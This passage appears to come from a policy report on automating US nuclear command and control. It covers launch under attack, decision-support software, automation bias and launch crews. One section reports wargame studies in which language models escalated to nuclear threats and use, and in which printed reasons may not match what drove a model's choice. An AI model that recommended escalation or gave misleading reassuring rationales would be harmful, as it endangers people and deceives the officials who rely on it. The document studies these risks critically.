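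There is some reason to expect the second outcome. In the early 1970s, the United States began deploying satellites that could detect missile launches within a minute. According to Blair, this made launch on warning feasible for the first time, and crews like his practised until they could fire within a minute or two of an order. The extra warning time could instead have been used entirely for deliberation. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said that the military never accepted riding out an attack at the operational level, and had built a process that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair adds that people who play the president in exercises still complain that the process rushes them.

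Saving three minutes in sending and carrying out the order would do more to prevent a mistake than saving three minutes before the briefing. It would let the president wait until minute 20 to decide, after the radar results are in. Time saved before the briefing would give the president longer to think but no more evidence, because the radars may not yet have detected anything. However, some of the time saved in sending and carrying out the order would come out of the crews' time to check that it is genuine.

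New weapons could also use up the time saved. Blair describes recent test launches of manoeuvring missiles whose flight paths were so confusing that staff notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama of possible threats while the missiles were in the air. If such missiles take longer to assess, faster software may only keep the president's decision time from shrinking.

More time could also improve the choice of response. A general who stood beside Jimmy Carter told Blair that, in one exercise, the president reacted angrily to a limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive one. In a real war, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have responded with everything it had left. The warning in that exercise was correct, so a better sensor would not have helped.

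### Who can advise, transmit and refuse

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. The National Security Council adopted this rule in 1948, and the Defense Department restated it in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The rule rests on policy tradition and the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

The advisers include the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the STRATCOM commander. The president does not need their agreement. Blair writes that most of those on the call would only listen unless the president asked for their views, and that some fail to join in time even in exercises. In a 2021 memorandum to Congress, General Mark Milley, then chairman, described himself as part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command. His job would be to help authenticate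 the order and make sure the president was fully informed.

The president would normally choose from prepared war plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase called the "football". If there were time, STRATCOM could prepare an alternative. The president would then read out a code from a card called the "biscuit" to prove his or her identity. The military, not the president, holds the codes that make a launch order valid, and it adds them to the order it sends to the crews.

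Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the president's order. Officers must obey only legal orders, so in principle they can refuse an illegal one. But according to the Congressional Research Service, General Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, has written that doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Officers would also have the least time and the least reason to raise legal doubts when responding to an apparent nuclear attack.

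In a poll that the Federation of American Scientists cites, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with this arrangement. Reformers, however, have mostly focused on first use, as in several bills introduced in 2025, because even they accept that a president under nuclear attack could not consult Congress. Participants in a 2019 workshop at STRATCOM discussed requiring a second official's consent. *NC3 Challenges Facing the Future System* (Hersman, Brewer and Claeys, 2020) reports that they could not resolve the concern that this would delay a response and weaken deterrence.

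Blair writes that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan allowed senior officers to order a nuclear response only if the country had suffered a confirmed nuclear strike and the leadership was dead or out of contact. This reduced the pressure to launch early, since killing the president would not have prevented retaliation. It also meant those officers could have started a full-scale strike that no president had chosen. Bill Clinton ended the practice in about 1993.

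### The dispute over launch under attack

People disagree about whether saving the silo missiles justifies putting a president under this pressure. The Biden administration stated in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States could launch during an attack but did not rely on doing so. Three former heads of STRATCOM, including Butler, have argued for giving up the option. The two sides debated the question in War on the Rocks in 2023.

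Kemp and Montoya, nuclear policy researchers at MIT, tested the claim that the United States must use its 400 silo missiles before Russia destroys them. They simulated four attack scenarios 10,000 times each, using public data on accuracy and blast effects. With one warhead aimed at each silo, about 205 missiles survived. When Russia fired every ballistic missile it had deployed, with three or four warheads for each silo, about 102 survived. Other writers have rounded the results up to "hundreds" of survivors, which fits only the lightest attack. The simulations assumed that no Russian missile malfunctions and that no explosion disrupts the warheads behind it, so a real attack would probably do less damage.

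In the heaviest attack, Russia would use 1,386 warheads to destroy about 300 of the 400 American missiles, which carry one warhead each. Kemp and Montoya argue that the surviving missiles could still hit the targets that remained worth attacking. By their count, attacking Russia's silos and its missile, bomber and submarine bases would take 300 American warheads, leaving 100 for all other targets. After an all-out Russian attack, the silos and bases would be empty and no longer worth hitting, so the United States would have 102 missiles for the targets it had planned to hit with 100.

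This match depends on Russia having fired everything. After the lightest attack, the United States would have twice as many missiles left, but many Russian silos would still be loaded. The results also look worse to a planner, because if only 102 of 400 missiles survived, the damage expectancy in the earlier example would fall from 0.81 to about 0.21 for any target assigned to a single silo missile.

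Lowther and Williams replied in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* (War on the Rocks) that the option exists mainly to deter an attack, not to save missiles. As long as the missiles might launch before Russian warheads arrive, Russian leaders cannot know whether they would hit empty silos, and Russia would have to destroy everything in one huge strike. If the missiles could not launch quickly, Russia could fire a smaller first wave, use satellites to see which silos had survived, and then strike those again.

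Contrary to this argument's assumption, the United States could give up the option without taking its missiles off alert. It could keep them ready to fire and wait for the first explosions. A second Russian wave would need about half an hour to arrive, and the surviving missiles could launch in that time. Lowther and Williams are right that uncertainty deters, but some would remain, because Russia could not verify that an American president would wait.

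Kemp and Montoya argue that the United States will retaliate against a real attack whether it fires before or after the warheads land, so the option to launch under attack adds launches only when the warning is false. This holds if the president and the communication links survive the attack, which is less certain than the survival of the silos.

The two sides also draw opposite lessons from past false alarms. Lowther and Williams compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes have never lined up, since in every past false alarm one safeguard caught the error that another had missed. Falcone and colleagues use the same comparison to argue against launch under attack. They say the deadline gives everyone a reason to trust the warning, which weakens several safeguards at once. The record favours Lowther and Williams, but staff dismissed the alarms of 1979 and 1980 within minutes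 and no president had to decide on them. These cases are therefore weak evidence of what a president would do with a convincing false alarm during a crisis.

Even if Russia destroyed every silo, the United States would have about 1,000 warheads on submarine missiles and several hundred more for its bombers. Lowther and Williams answer that submarines in port are easy targets, even for conventional cruise missiles, and that the bombers have not been on daily nuclear alert since 1991. They also expect better sensors to make submarines harder to hide, but they concede that submarines in the deep ocean can survive today. Kemp and Montoya note that the United States could restore the launch-under-attack option if that changed.

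The strongest argument against relying on ride-out is that a first strike could leave nobody able to order the launch of the surviving missiles. Blair doubted that the president and the communication links would survive such a strike, and thought the command network would probably collapse within hours, if not minutes. Yet he also wanted to abolish launch on warning, because he considered it unsafe and, in many attacks, too slow to work. He proposed instead a command system that could survive an attack.

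Admiral James Winnefeld, a former NORAD commander, has proposed a compromise called "decide under attack". The president would respond to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, and could cancel it if the warning proved false. The forces would still carry out the strike if the president died in the meantime. The United States could therefore retaliate even if it lost its leadership, but any silo missiles held back during the delay could still be destroyed. An adversary could also fake an attack and then jam the cancellation, as Falcone and colleagues acknowledge. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, expects the military to reject the idea because it would cause problems for deterrence and for reassuring allies.

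On the public evidence, the critics have the better case about the weapons, at least while the submarines stay hidden. That could change if Russia deployed many more warheads. Lowther and Williams expected Russia to exceed the limits of New START, the treaty that capped both arsenals and was due to expire in 2026. The silo force is likely to remain for decades. *Forced Into the Right Decision?* (Fetter, 2026) reports that the estimated cost of its new missile, Sentinel, rose from $78 billion in 2020 to $141 billion in 2025. Fetter thinks extending the life of the existing missiles would have been much cheaper.

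### How the dispute affects the case for automation

If the United States must launch its silo missiles before the incoming warheads land, every minute that software saves has military value, and an analyst who stops to check a warning puts the missiles at risk. The case for automating detection, briefing and transmission is then strong, even if automation makes them somewhat less reliable. If the United States can wait, accuracy matters more than speed, and staff could take another ten minutes to compare sensors, or wait for an explosion.

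A country that plans to ride out an attack still needs early warning. Warning gives bombers time to take off and the president time to leave Washington, and both can turn back if the alarm is false. Automation could help with such steps at less risk, because a mistake could be reversed. It could also help keep damaged communication links working, which would address Blair's main worry about ride-out.

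The half-hour attack is also an extreme case. Hersman and colleagues expect many future nuclear crises to unfold over days, weeks or months. These could include limited nuclear use or a war with North Korea. A president in such a crisis might have plenty of time, and a process designed to save minutes could lead the president to decide sooner than necessary.

### Other nuclear states

Other countries face different deadlines. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, at least one of which is always on patrol, so it has no silo missiles to lose by waiting. France also has no silo missiles and relies on submarines and aircraft. China officially promises never to use nuclear weapons first. That promise would allow it to launch under attack, but it has traditionally planned to retaliate after absorbing a strike.

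A missile fired across the border between India and Pakistan could reach a major city in minutes. The American procedure Blair describes allows 10 minutes for warning and briefing and another 10 for the order and launch, longer than such a flight would last. Faster software could shorten some of those steps, but it could not extend the flight to half an hour. In these two countries, forces and leaders that can survive a first strike would give a leader more time to think than automation would.

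## Software that advises the decision-maker

A president with a few minutes to choose a response cannot study raw satellite data or read a full war plan, and has to work from what staff and software have prepared. Decision-support software summarises a situation, or generates or compares options, for the decision-maker. Even a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons can depend on such software for almost all information about an attack.

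### What the American system does now

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the decision-support part of American NC3. The primer is based on open sources, and some of its details are inferences, because much of the system is classified.

When sensors report a launch, the software calculates each missile's path and when and where it will land. It also compares the tracks with intelligence databases to help staff judge whether the alarm is real. Other programs keep a running record of which American forces are ready, so staff don't have to call each unit. At STRATCOM and NORAD, software presents response options with their consequences, and commanders can run "what-if" simulations. Staff see the results on maps and live dashboards. After a person has decided, another program composes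 the coded order.

Analysts and commanders verify the results, but Saltini and colleagues note that the short timelines leave much of the calculation to software that staff configured in advance. An officer can notice that a predicted impact point looks odd, but cannot redo the calculations for hundreds of warheads. This reliance on software has been tolerable partly because the calculations are familiar. Physics determines a missile's path and a readiness report is a count, so fixed rules are enough for both, and engineers can test those rules against real missile flights and units.

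### What modernisation could add

The United States is replacing much of this equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2025 Congressional Budget Office estimate that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to be used mainly in warning and decision support. It would combine sensor data faster, help distinguish warheads from decoys, and recommend courses of action "within moments", while commanders would still make the final decision.

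They think it highly likely that this work has already begun, and cite agreements that give three American nuclear weapons laboratories access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements are weak evidence, because they concern research and the evaluation of the models' risks, and the laboratories design weapons rather than run the command system. The primer also names a naval data link as a likely place for AI, although the contractor's description of the link doesn't mention AI. The primer may still be right about where this work is heading, because STRATCOM's commanders have said much the same in public.

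In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the advice that comes before a launch as well as the launch itself. But it is limited to critical actions, and people may not think of it as an action at all when a program discards a response option before anyone sees the list.

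Cotton also wrote of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in nuclear systems, which suggests that adoption was at an early stage. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told an intelligence conference in August 2026 that AI could provide decision-support tools and wargaming systems that quickly model missions, and would improve human decisions without replacing people in the important ones. He also said that the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage", and that the United States was not yet where it needed to be in deploying new technology.

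In the same speech, Correll warned that adversaries could use AI to produce convincing disinformation and to support targeting in ways that "compress decision timelines" (Breaking Defense, *‘No such thing as a regional conflict anymore,’ STRATCOM chief says*, 2026). Shorter timelines make faster software more attractive, but the risk of disinformation is a reason to spend longer checking its inputs.

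### Summaries, options and recommendations

A decision-support tool can summarise the situation, generate options, or recommend one and predict its consequences. A person formally decides in every case, but the tool can influence the choice through what it leaves out, how it orders information and how it displays confidence.

Blair's one-minute briefing has room for about 150 spoken words, so a summary has to leave things out. If the software's summary gives the number of missiles, their targets and "high confidence", but omits that the radars have not yet had a chance to detect anything, every statement in it is true, but the president doesn't know that the warning rests on one kind of sensor. A doubt that comes after a casualty estimate may also get little attention. "High confidence" might mean that two sensors agree, or only that one program is sure of its own classification. Staff who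 used to assemble the picture themselves might have caught the omission. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns about handing too much of this kind of thinking to a machine.

*Generating options* gives software influence over what a president can choose. It could assemble many more options than the prepared war plans contain, tailored to the attack, but it would have to pick a few because nobody could present them all in a minute. If it dropped "wait for the radar" from the list, the president could still wait, but would have to think of it unprompted. A list that runs from a token strike to an all-out one also makes the options in the middle look moderate. The figures beside each option can mislead as well. Planners can use engineering data to estimate how many silos a strike would destroy, but they have no comparable data on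 how the enemy would respond. A display that gives a number only for the damage draws attention away from the risk of escalation.

A tool that recommends or predicts takes over part of the judgement. In written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Correll said that a commander recommending the use of strategic forces would probably weigh factors including the president's objectives, the consequences of using the forces and of not using them, and the effects on the vital interests of the United States and its allies. He added that it was difficult to be precise because what mattered would depend on the circumstances. Software that ranked the options would need a way to weigh these factors against each other, and its developers would have settled on one, deliberately or not, before the crisis began.

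A ranking can also hide how close the options are. Suppose a tool predicts a 62 percent chance that one response ends the war and a 58 percent chance for another. If each figure could be off by 20 points in either direction, the ranking is almost meaningless, but the screen still shows one option at the top. An adviser who wants to overrule it has to explain within a minute or two why the computer is wrong.

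### How readily people defer

Whether this software matters depends on how people treat its advice. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024) that automation bias can erode a user's ability to control a system even when the user is in the loop.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting. The researchers gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, with human or AI decision aids described as either highly competent or less competent. They preregistered their predictions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust in the machine also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's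 general trust in AI and the description of the aid's competence.

The effect of the description matters for how a display should show confidence, because it means a label can change how people use the same kind of advice. The curve is also worrying for nuclear decisions, because a senior official who uses a chatbot at work but knows little about how developers train one could easily be at its worst point. But the participants were ordinary adults, and their mistakes had no consequences comparable to a nuclear war.

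*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a group from the United States Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that the military group was less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated views of AI. The paper calls this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging about command-centre staff, although the paper proposes repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers and with officers later in their careers. It is less reassuring about presidents, who are civilians and may have had no such training. Even a well-trained operator can't correct a bad decision by senior commanders about how to use the software, a risk the paper treats as separate from automation bias.

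Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. That is plausible for software that people use every day and whose mistakes they can see. But a tool for advising a president under nuclear attack would run only in tests and exercises, where the organisers choose the scenario, so staff could use it for years without learning how often it would be wrong in a war.

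More accurate software can still let more bad advice reach the president if the officer using it checks it less carefully. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a tool gives bad advice in 2 percent of crises, and an officer who works through the problem independently catches 80 percent of those errors. Bad advice then reaches the president in 0.4 percent of crises. If a new version halves the error rate to 1 percent, but the officer trusts it so much that he catches only 20 percent of its errors, bad advice reaches the president in 0.8 percent of crises, twice as often as before.

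Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better procedures. For nuclear advice, one such procedure would have an officer record a judgement before seeing the machine's. Under Blair's timeline, this would take up part of the president's seven minutes.

### Language models as leaders in a crisis

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, could summarise information, generate options and make recommendations. There is no public evidence of one advising an American president on nuclear use, so researchers have studied how these models behave in simulated crises.

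In early work from 2024, Rivera and colleagues let models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, and reported that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". This comparison is the closest this research has to a human baseline, but the game had no nuclear options, so it could not test whether models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons.

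*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three models (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen move with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

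| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages show how often each model reached or exceeded that level. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, so each percentage is based on only 14 appearances, and a single appearance changes it by about 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule, although it had already chosen severe nuclear moves. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

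A deadline seemed to change GPT-5.2's behaviour most. The model used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. The result is still a concern for anyone who wants such a model to help under a launch-under-attack timeline.

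The games also tested the models' predictions, which were fairly accurate in open-ended games. Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out war. In games with deadlines, the predictions sometimes failed badly. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack, and on one of those occasions it had noted that the restraint might be hiding preparations for a strike. Forecasts based on an enemy's past behaviour are most likely to fail when the enemy does something new, such as launching a nuclear attack.

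*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler test on a larger scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models recommended a course of action to a particular country, and each answered every version of every question five times, for 380,560 responses in total. The escalation questions had five options, from no escalation to nuclear use.

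The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the gap between them. Part of the gap arises because a small chance on each turn adds up over a game. A model with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about a third of 20-turn games, if the turns were independent. The rest probably comes from facing an opponent who also escalates and from playing a game that has a winner.

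Jensen and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of escalation questions. On 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others; DeepSeek-V3.2 did so on 42 percent. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, an official who asks once has a 40 percent chance of getting that advice, with no indication that asking again might reverse it.

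When the researchers added one sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possibility, nuclear choices rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and did not fall significantly for any model. So a tool that summarises a crisis in alarming terms could lead another tool, or the same one, to make a more dangerous recommendation. The country being advised made a larger difference than the wording. Averaged over all eight models, nuclear choices made up 31 percent of the advice to North Korea and 10 percent of the advice to the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

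Jensen and colleagues cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) for the finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. There is no obvious strategic reason for this difference.

### What the games cannot show

As Payne notes, the rates of nuclear use in his games are remarkably high by historical standards, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. People playing the same game under the same rules would be a better baseline, because people may take risks in a wargame that they would never take in office. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues make that comparison. The studies therefore support the claim that these models sometimes recommend nuclear threats and, in some settings, readily use nuclear weapons, but not the claim that they are more dangerous than a human adviser.

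Payne's models also played leaders, whereas a real adviser would be a product configured with its own instructions, documents and safeguards. Jensen and colleagues did ask for recommendations, but the models had to choose from a fixed list with no option to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information. Petrov helped in 1983 by doubting the warning, and a multiple-choice test without that option can't measure whether a model would do the same.

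The researchers checked how much the fixed list mattered by repeating some questions with "None of the above" added. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses. Across all topics, the models proposed 40 alternatives, and at least one expert coder matched 28 of these to the answer the model had most often given before. Most proposals combined existing options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed list had little effect on the general direction of the advice, but it removed the conditions, which might matter most in a real crisis.

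The biggest gap in the evidence is that neither kind of experiment tested people using a model's advice in a nuclear crisis. Horowitz and Kahn measured how people respond to a machine's advice, but not on nuclear matters. Payne, like Jensen and colleagues, measured what models choose in nuclear crises, but with no person deciding whether to follow them. To estimate the danger of a real tool, researchers would have to put experienced officials in the same crisis with and without it and compare their decisions. Even that experiment could not reproduce a president's fear or sense of responsibility. The existing results also apply only to the model versions tested.

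### Whether to build such tools

Supporters can fairly say that prepared plans and a one-minute briefing are a poor basis for the choice. Software could offer options that fit the actual attack, including smaller ones. It could also show the likely consequences of an impulsive choice, which might have helped in the exercise where Jimmy Carter answered a limited strike with a massive one. However, more options take longer to compare, so they help most in slow crises and in planning, when staff can examine them and reject the bad ones.

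The better argument for such software is that it can catch errors. In the false alarm of June 1980, command posts received different numbers, and software could flag such a conflict immediately. It could also point out that a summary has left out a silent radar, or that an order does not match the option the president named. Staff would lose some time when it raised a false objection, but an error it missed would leave them no worse off than before, provided they were still looking for errors themselves.

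Opponents object that nobody can see why a language model gave a particular answer. Developers can make a model print its reasons, but those may not be what produced the answer. The printed reasons can also sound reassuring, as when GPT-5.2 described one of its nuclear campaigns as "strictly limited to military targets". Human advisers can also hide or misunderstand their motives, but a president can question an adviser whose record and biases are familiar, and several advisers may disagree. If they all consulted the same software beforehand, their agreement would be weak evidence that the software was right, just as two sensors with overlapping errors are a weak check on each other.

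The lack of real data on nuclear war is harder to overcome. It makes the software's forecasts doubtful, though supporters can reply that human experts' forecasts are equally doubtful because experts also reason from theory and exercises. An expert can, however, admit to not knowing how an adversary will respond, while a tool that has to rank options will produce a ranking even when nobody knows.

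Designers could reduce false confidence by running a model many times and showing how much the answers vary. This would have exposed much of DeepSeek's instability. But a model can be consistent without having good judgement. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on the escalation questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

This evidence makes a reasonably good case for software that checks facts and flags contradictions, as long as staff can still see the underlying data. The case is weak for software that recommends a response during a launch-under-attack decision, when there is no time to question the advice.

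## Command receipt and the crews who act on a launch order

After the president chooses a response, the order must reach crews in underground capsules, submarines and bombers, who must confirm that the message is genuine, then act on it or refuse. Nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile, so its crew are the last people who can stop a mistaken launch.

### How an order reaches the crews

The Pentagon's command centre sends the order as a short coded message to the crews and the other command posts at the same time. Harvey (2019) writes in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* that the president might instead communicate the decision to the secretary of defense, the STRATCOM commander or a senior officer in an airborne command post, who would have it relayed to the forces.

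The message can travel by land line, undersea cable, radio or satellite. Designers try to provide at least two physically separate links that can survive an attack. Where possible, these links are two-way, so that a bomber crew can receive an order to turn back before a strike or report damage after one. The network must also carry the order to stop fighting.

When the message arrives, the crew authenticates it against codes they already hold. Two people must agree before the crew can act. This two-person rule also covers maintaining and transporting the warheads, and the military screens everyone who does such work through a reliability programme.

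The two-person rule stops one disturbed or disloyal officer from acting alone, but it also gives each officer a veto. If each officer independently had a 5 percent chance of refusing or freezing when a valid order arrived, a crew of two would fail to launch almost 10 percent of the time.

A correct authentication code shows that the order came through the authorised system, but not that the president chose to give it. Blair writes that launch officers like him would not have known the difference.

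### October 1973 in a launch bunker

One night in October 1973, Blair and his crewmate were on duty in their capsule in Montana when the Pentagon ordered them to prepare to fire. They took the launch keys and codes from the safe and strapped themselves into their chairs in case Soviet warheads exploded nearby. While they waited for the launch order, which never came, they sealed the capsule against blast and reviewed how to generate oxygen by hand.

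Neither man knew why the alert had begun. According to Blair, a few senior officials, including Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, had put American forces on alert worldwide because they feared that Soviet troops would join the Arab forces fighting Israel. President Nixon had gone to bed "under the influence" and did not know about the alert. Schlesinger had earlier told the Pentagon to contact him or Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order that Nixon gave unexpectedly.

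The alert message passed every test available to the crew, although the president had not ordered the alert. Their training also made it hard for the two men to question any order that followed, because hundreds of hours in simulators had taught them to expect a launch order and then escalation to a full nuclear exchange. This account of the bunker relies on one man's memory, published more than 46 years later, but a crew on any night would face the same limits on what it could know.

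Schlesinger's instruction created a human check at the sending end, among people who knew what state the president was in. It might have stopped a drunken order, but it might also have delayed a lawful one while officers looked for Schlesinger or Kissinger.

Blair also writes that he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. He gives no date and cites no record, so the claim rests on his word alone. He also doesn't explain who noticed the mistake or whether the message would have passed the crews' authentication. If it would have passed, the ordinary check would not have prevented a launch, and only somebody's suspicion could have.

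### The disputed order on Okinawa

John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, describes a mistake of that second kind. He says his crew on the Japanese island of Okinawa received an order to launch its four nuclear missiles on 28 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis. According to *The Okinawa missiles of October*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the order went to eight crews with 32 missiles between them, and all the codes matched.

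According to Bordne, the crew's captain, William Bassett, became suspicious because only one of his four missiles was aimed at the Soviet Union. A lieutenant in charge of another crew was going ahead with the launch, so Bassett sent two armed airmen to stop him. He then asked the major who had sent the order to confirm or cancel it, and the major, sounding very nervous, cancelled it.

There are good reasons to doubt this. Stars and Stripes, the American military newspaper, interviewed six other airmen assigned to the Okinawa sites during the crisis for *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near-launch*, and all of them disputed the story. One, who belonged to a team that reviewed the crews' actions, was certain his team would have had to investigate such an event. Another said Bordne could not have known the missiles' targets. Bassett is dead, and Air Force historians found no record of the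 incident.

The Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that an unnamed member of Bordne's crew confirmed the launch order. Stars and Stripes found the man, who said he had been in the power room and had never heard of an order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

None of this disproves the story. Scott Sagan, who has studied nuclear accidents, told the newspaper that the incident's absence from the unit's official history would not settle the matter, because the military sometimes covers up embarrassing events. But one man's account, disputed by people who served with him, is not enough to establish the incident as a near-launch.

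The story is still useful as a hypothetical case. Authentication would not have caught the error, because the codes were correct. Bassett would have caught it by noticing that the targets made no sense, much as Petrov noticed that five missiles would be an odd first strike.

### Whether crews should be able to refuse

The people at this stage therefore have two functions. Almost everyone wants them to check that an order is genuine. Their ability to refuse a genuine order that seems wrong is more controversial.

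The case for refusal is that a person can react to things that no code captures. A crew might notice that an order arrived on a quiet day with no prior alert, or that it contradicted a message sent a minute earlier. A leader who wanted to start a war for no good reason would also have to rely on many other people to carry it out, an obstacle that a fully automatic link would remove.

The opposing argument is that deterrence depends on an attacker expecting the crews to obey. Blair's instructors told trainees that their willingness to turn the keys was crucial to deterrence, and he and his fellow officers signed documents promising to do so. A STRATCOM instruction obtained by the Nautilus Institute defines the reliability of its command and control procedures as the probability that crews "will receive a valid Emergency Action Message" and do everything needed to commit the weapon. Under this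 definition, a crew's refusal on grounds of conscience counts as a failure, as a broken radio would.

Crews also have not seen the warning data or heard the president's reasons, and in a real attack they would have only a minute or two to decide. A crew that refused because the order felt wrong could easily be mistaken. There is also a democratic objection to letting unelected launch officers overrule an elected president.

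Both sides tend to overstate what a few refusals would do. If 5 percent of crews refused during a real nuclear war, about 95 percent of the surviving force would still fire, which would not reassure any sensible attacker. Scattered refusals would also do little to prevent a mistaken launch. Suppose a mistaken order reached eight crews and each had an even chance of refusing, independently of the others. All eight would refuse only 1 time in 256, so some missiles would almost certainly be launched.

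Refusal works much better when the order goes to a single crew, as it might in a limited strike from one submarine. It also works better when the crew can question the order. In Bordne's story, Bassett stopped the whole launch by questioning the major, whereas refusing alone would have spared only his own crew's targets. Questioning an order takes time and a two-way link, and a crew launching under attack may have neither.

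Another possibility is to put the check higher in the chain of command, where people know more. Blair proposed that a president's order to use nuclear weapons first should go through the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of STRATCOM, who could stop an illegitimate order before any crew received it. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman made a milder proposal, in which the secretary would confirm that a first-use order really came from the president and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Blair didn't think extra signatures would help with launch on warning, because they wouldn't give anyone more time or information. The crew would still be the last check under launch on warning, where a false alarm is most dangerous.

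### What machines could take over

Automation could enter this stage at several points, with very different effects on the crew.

| What the machine does | Which human check it removes |
|---|---|
| Chooses a working link for the message | None |
| Reroutes traffic after part of the network fails | None |
| Authenticates the order, while the crew still launches | The crew's own check that the order is genuine |
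| Sends the order straight to the missile | The crew's check and its chance to refuse |

*Routing and repair* are the easiest to defend. If explosions or jamming cut a link, software could find another path much faster than an operator could, and the crew would still authenticate whatever arrived. This may not require AI, because the internet already routes around failures by fixed rules. Machine learning might help predict which links are about to fail or distinguish jamming from physical damage, but training data would be as scarce as in threat detection.

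Faster routing would also deliver a mistaken order faster. Software could help guard against this without removing any existing check, for instance by holding an exercise message that was about to go out as a real one until a person had looked at it.

*Authentication by machine* is harder to judge. Comparing codes is mechanical work, and a computer doesn't get tired or frightened. In Blair's timeline, crews have about two minutes to authenticate the order and prepare the missiles, so having a machine compare the codes could give them more time to think. But a crew that sees the word "valid" on a screen may take it as a reason to fire, when it only means that the codes match. The crew could still formally refuse, but might get out of the habit of questioning orders. It would be safer for the machine and the crew to check the order separately, with a launch only if both accept it.

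*Direct transmission* removes both functions. A missile's electronics could check that a command was correct, but not why it had been sent. The American airborne system can fire Minuteman missiles without their ground crews, but officers aboard the aircraft still have to act on the order, so it is not direct transmission. A direct link would deliver the order even if the crews were dead or unwilling, and it would save a minute or two, but it would also send any mistake made further up the chain straight to the weapon.

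There is little public evidence that the United States uses AI for any of these tasks. Cortino and Murphy list new airborne command posts, communication satellites and launch equipment among the planned replacements, and describe a shift towards internet-like networks. They do not describe AI that routes or authenticates launch orders.

### War games about a network under attack

The more digital a network is, the more reason an adversary has to attack it with software. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players in 115 teams to study how leaders might react. The players included military officers, officials, academics and students, and about 16 percent had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people played the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour.

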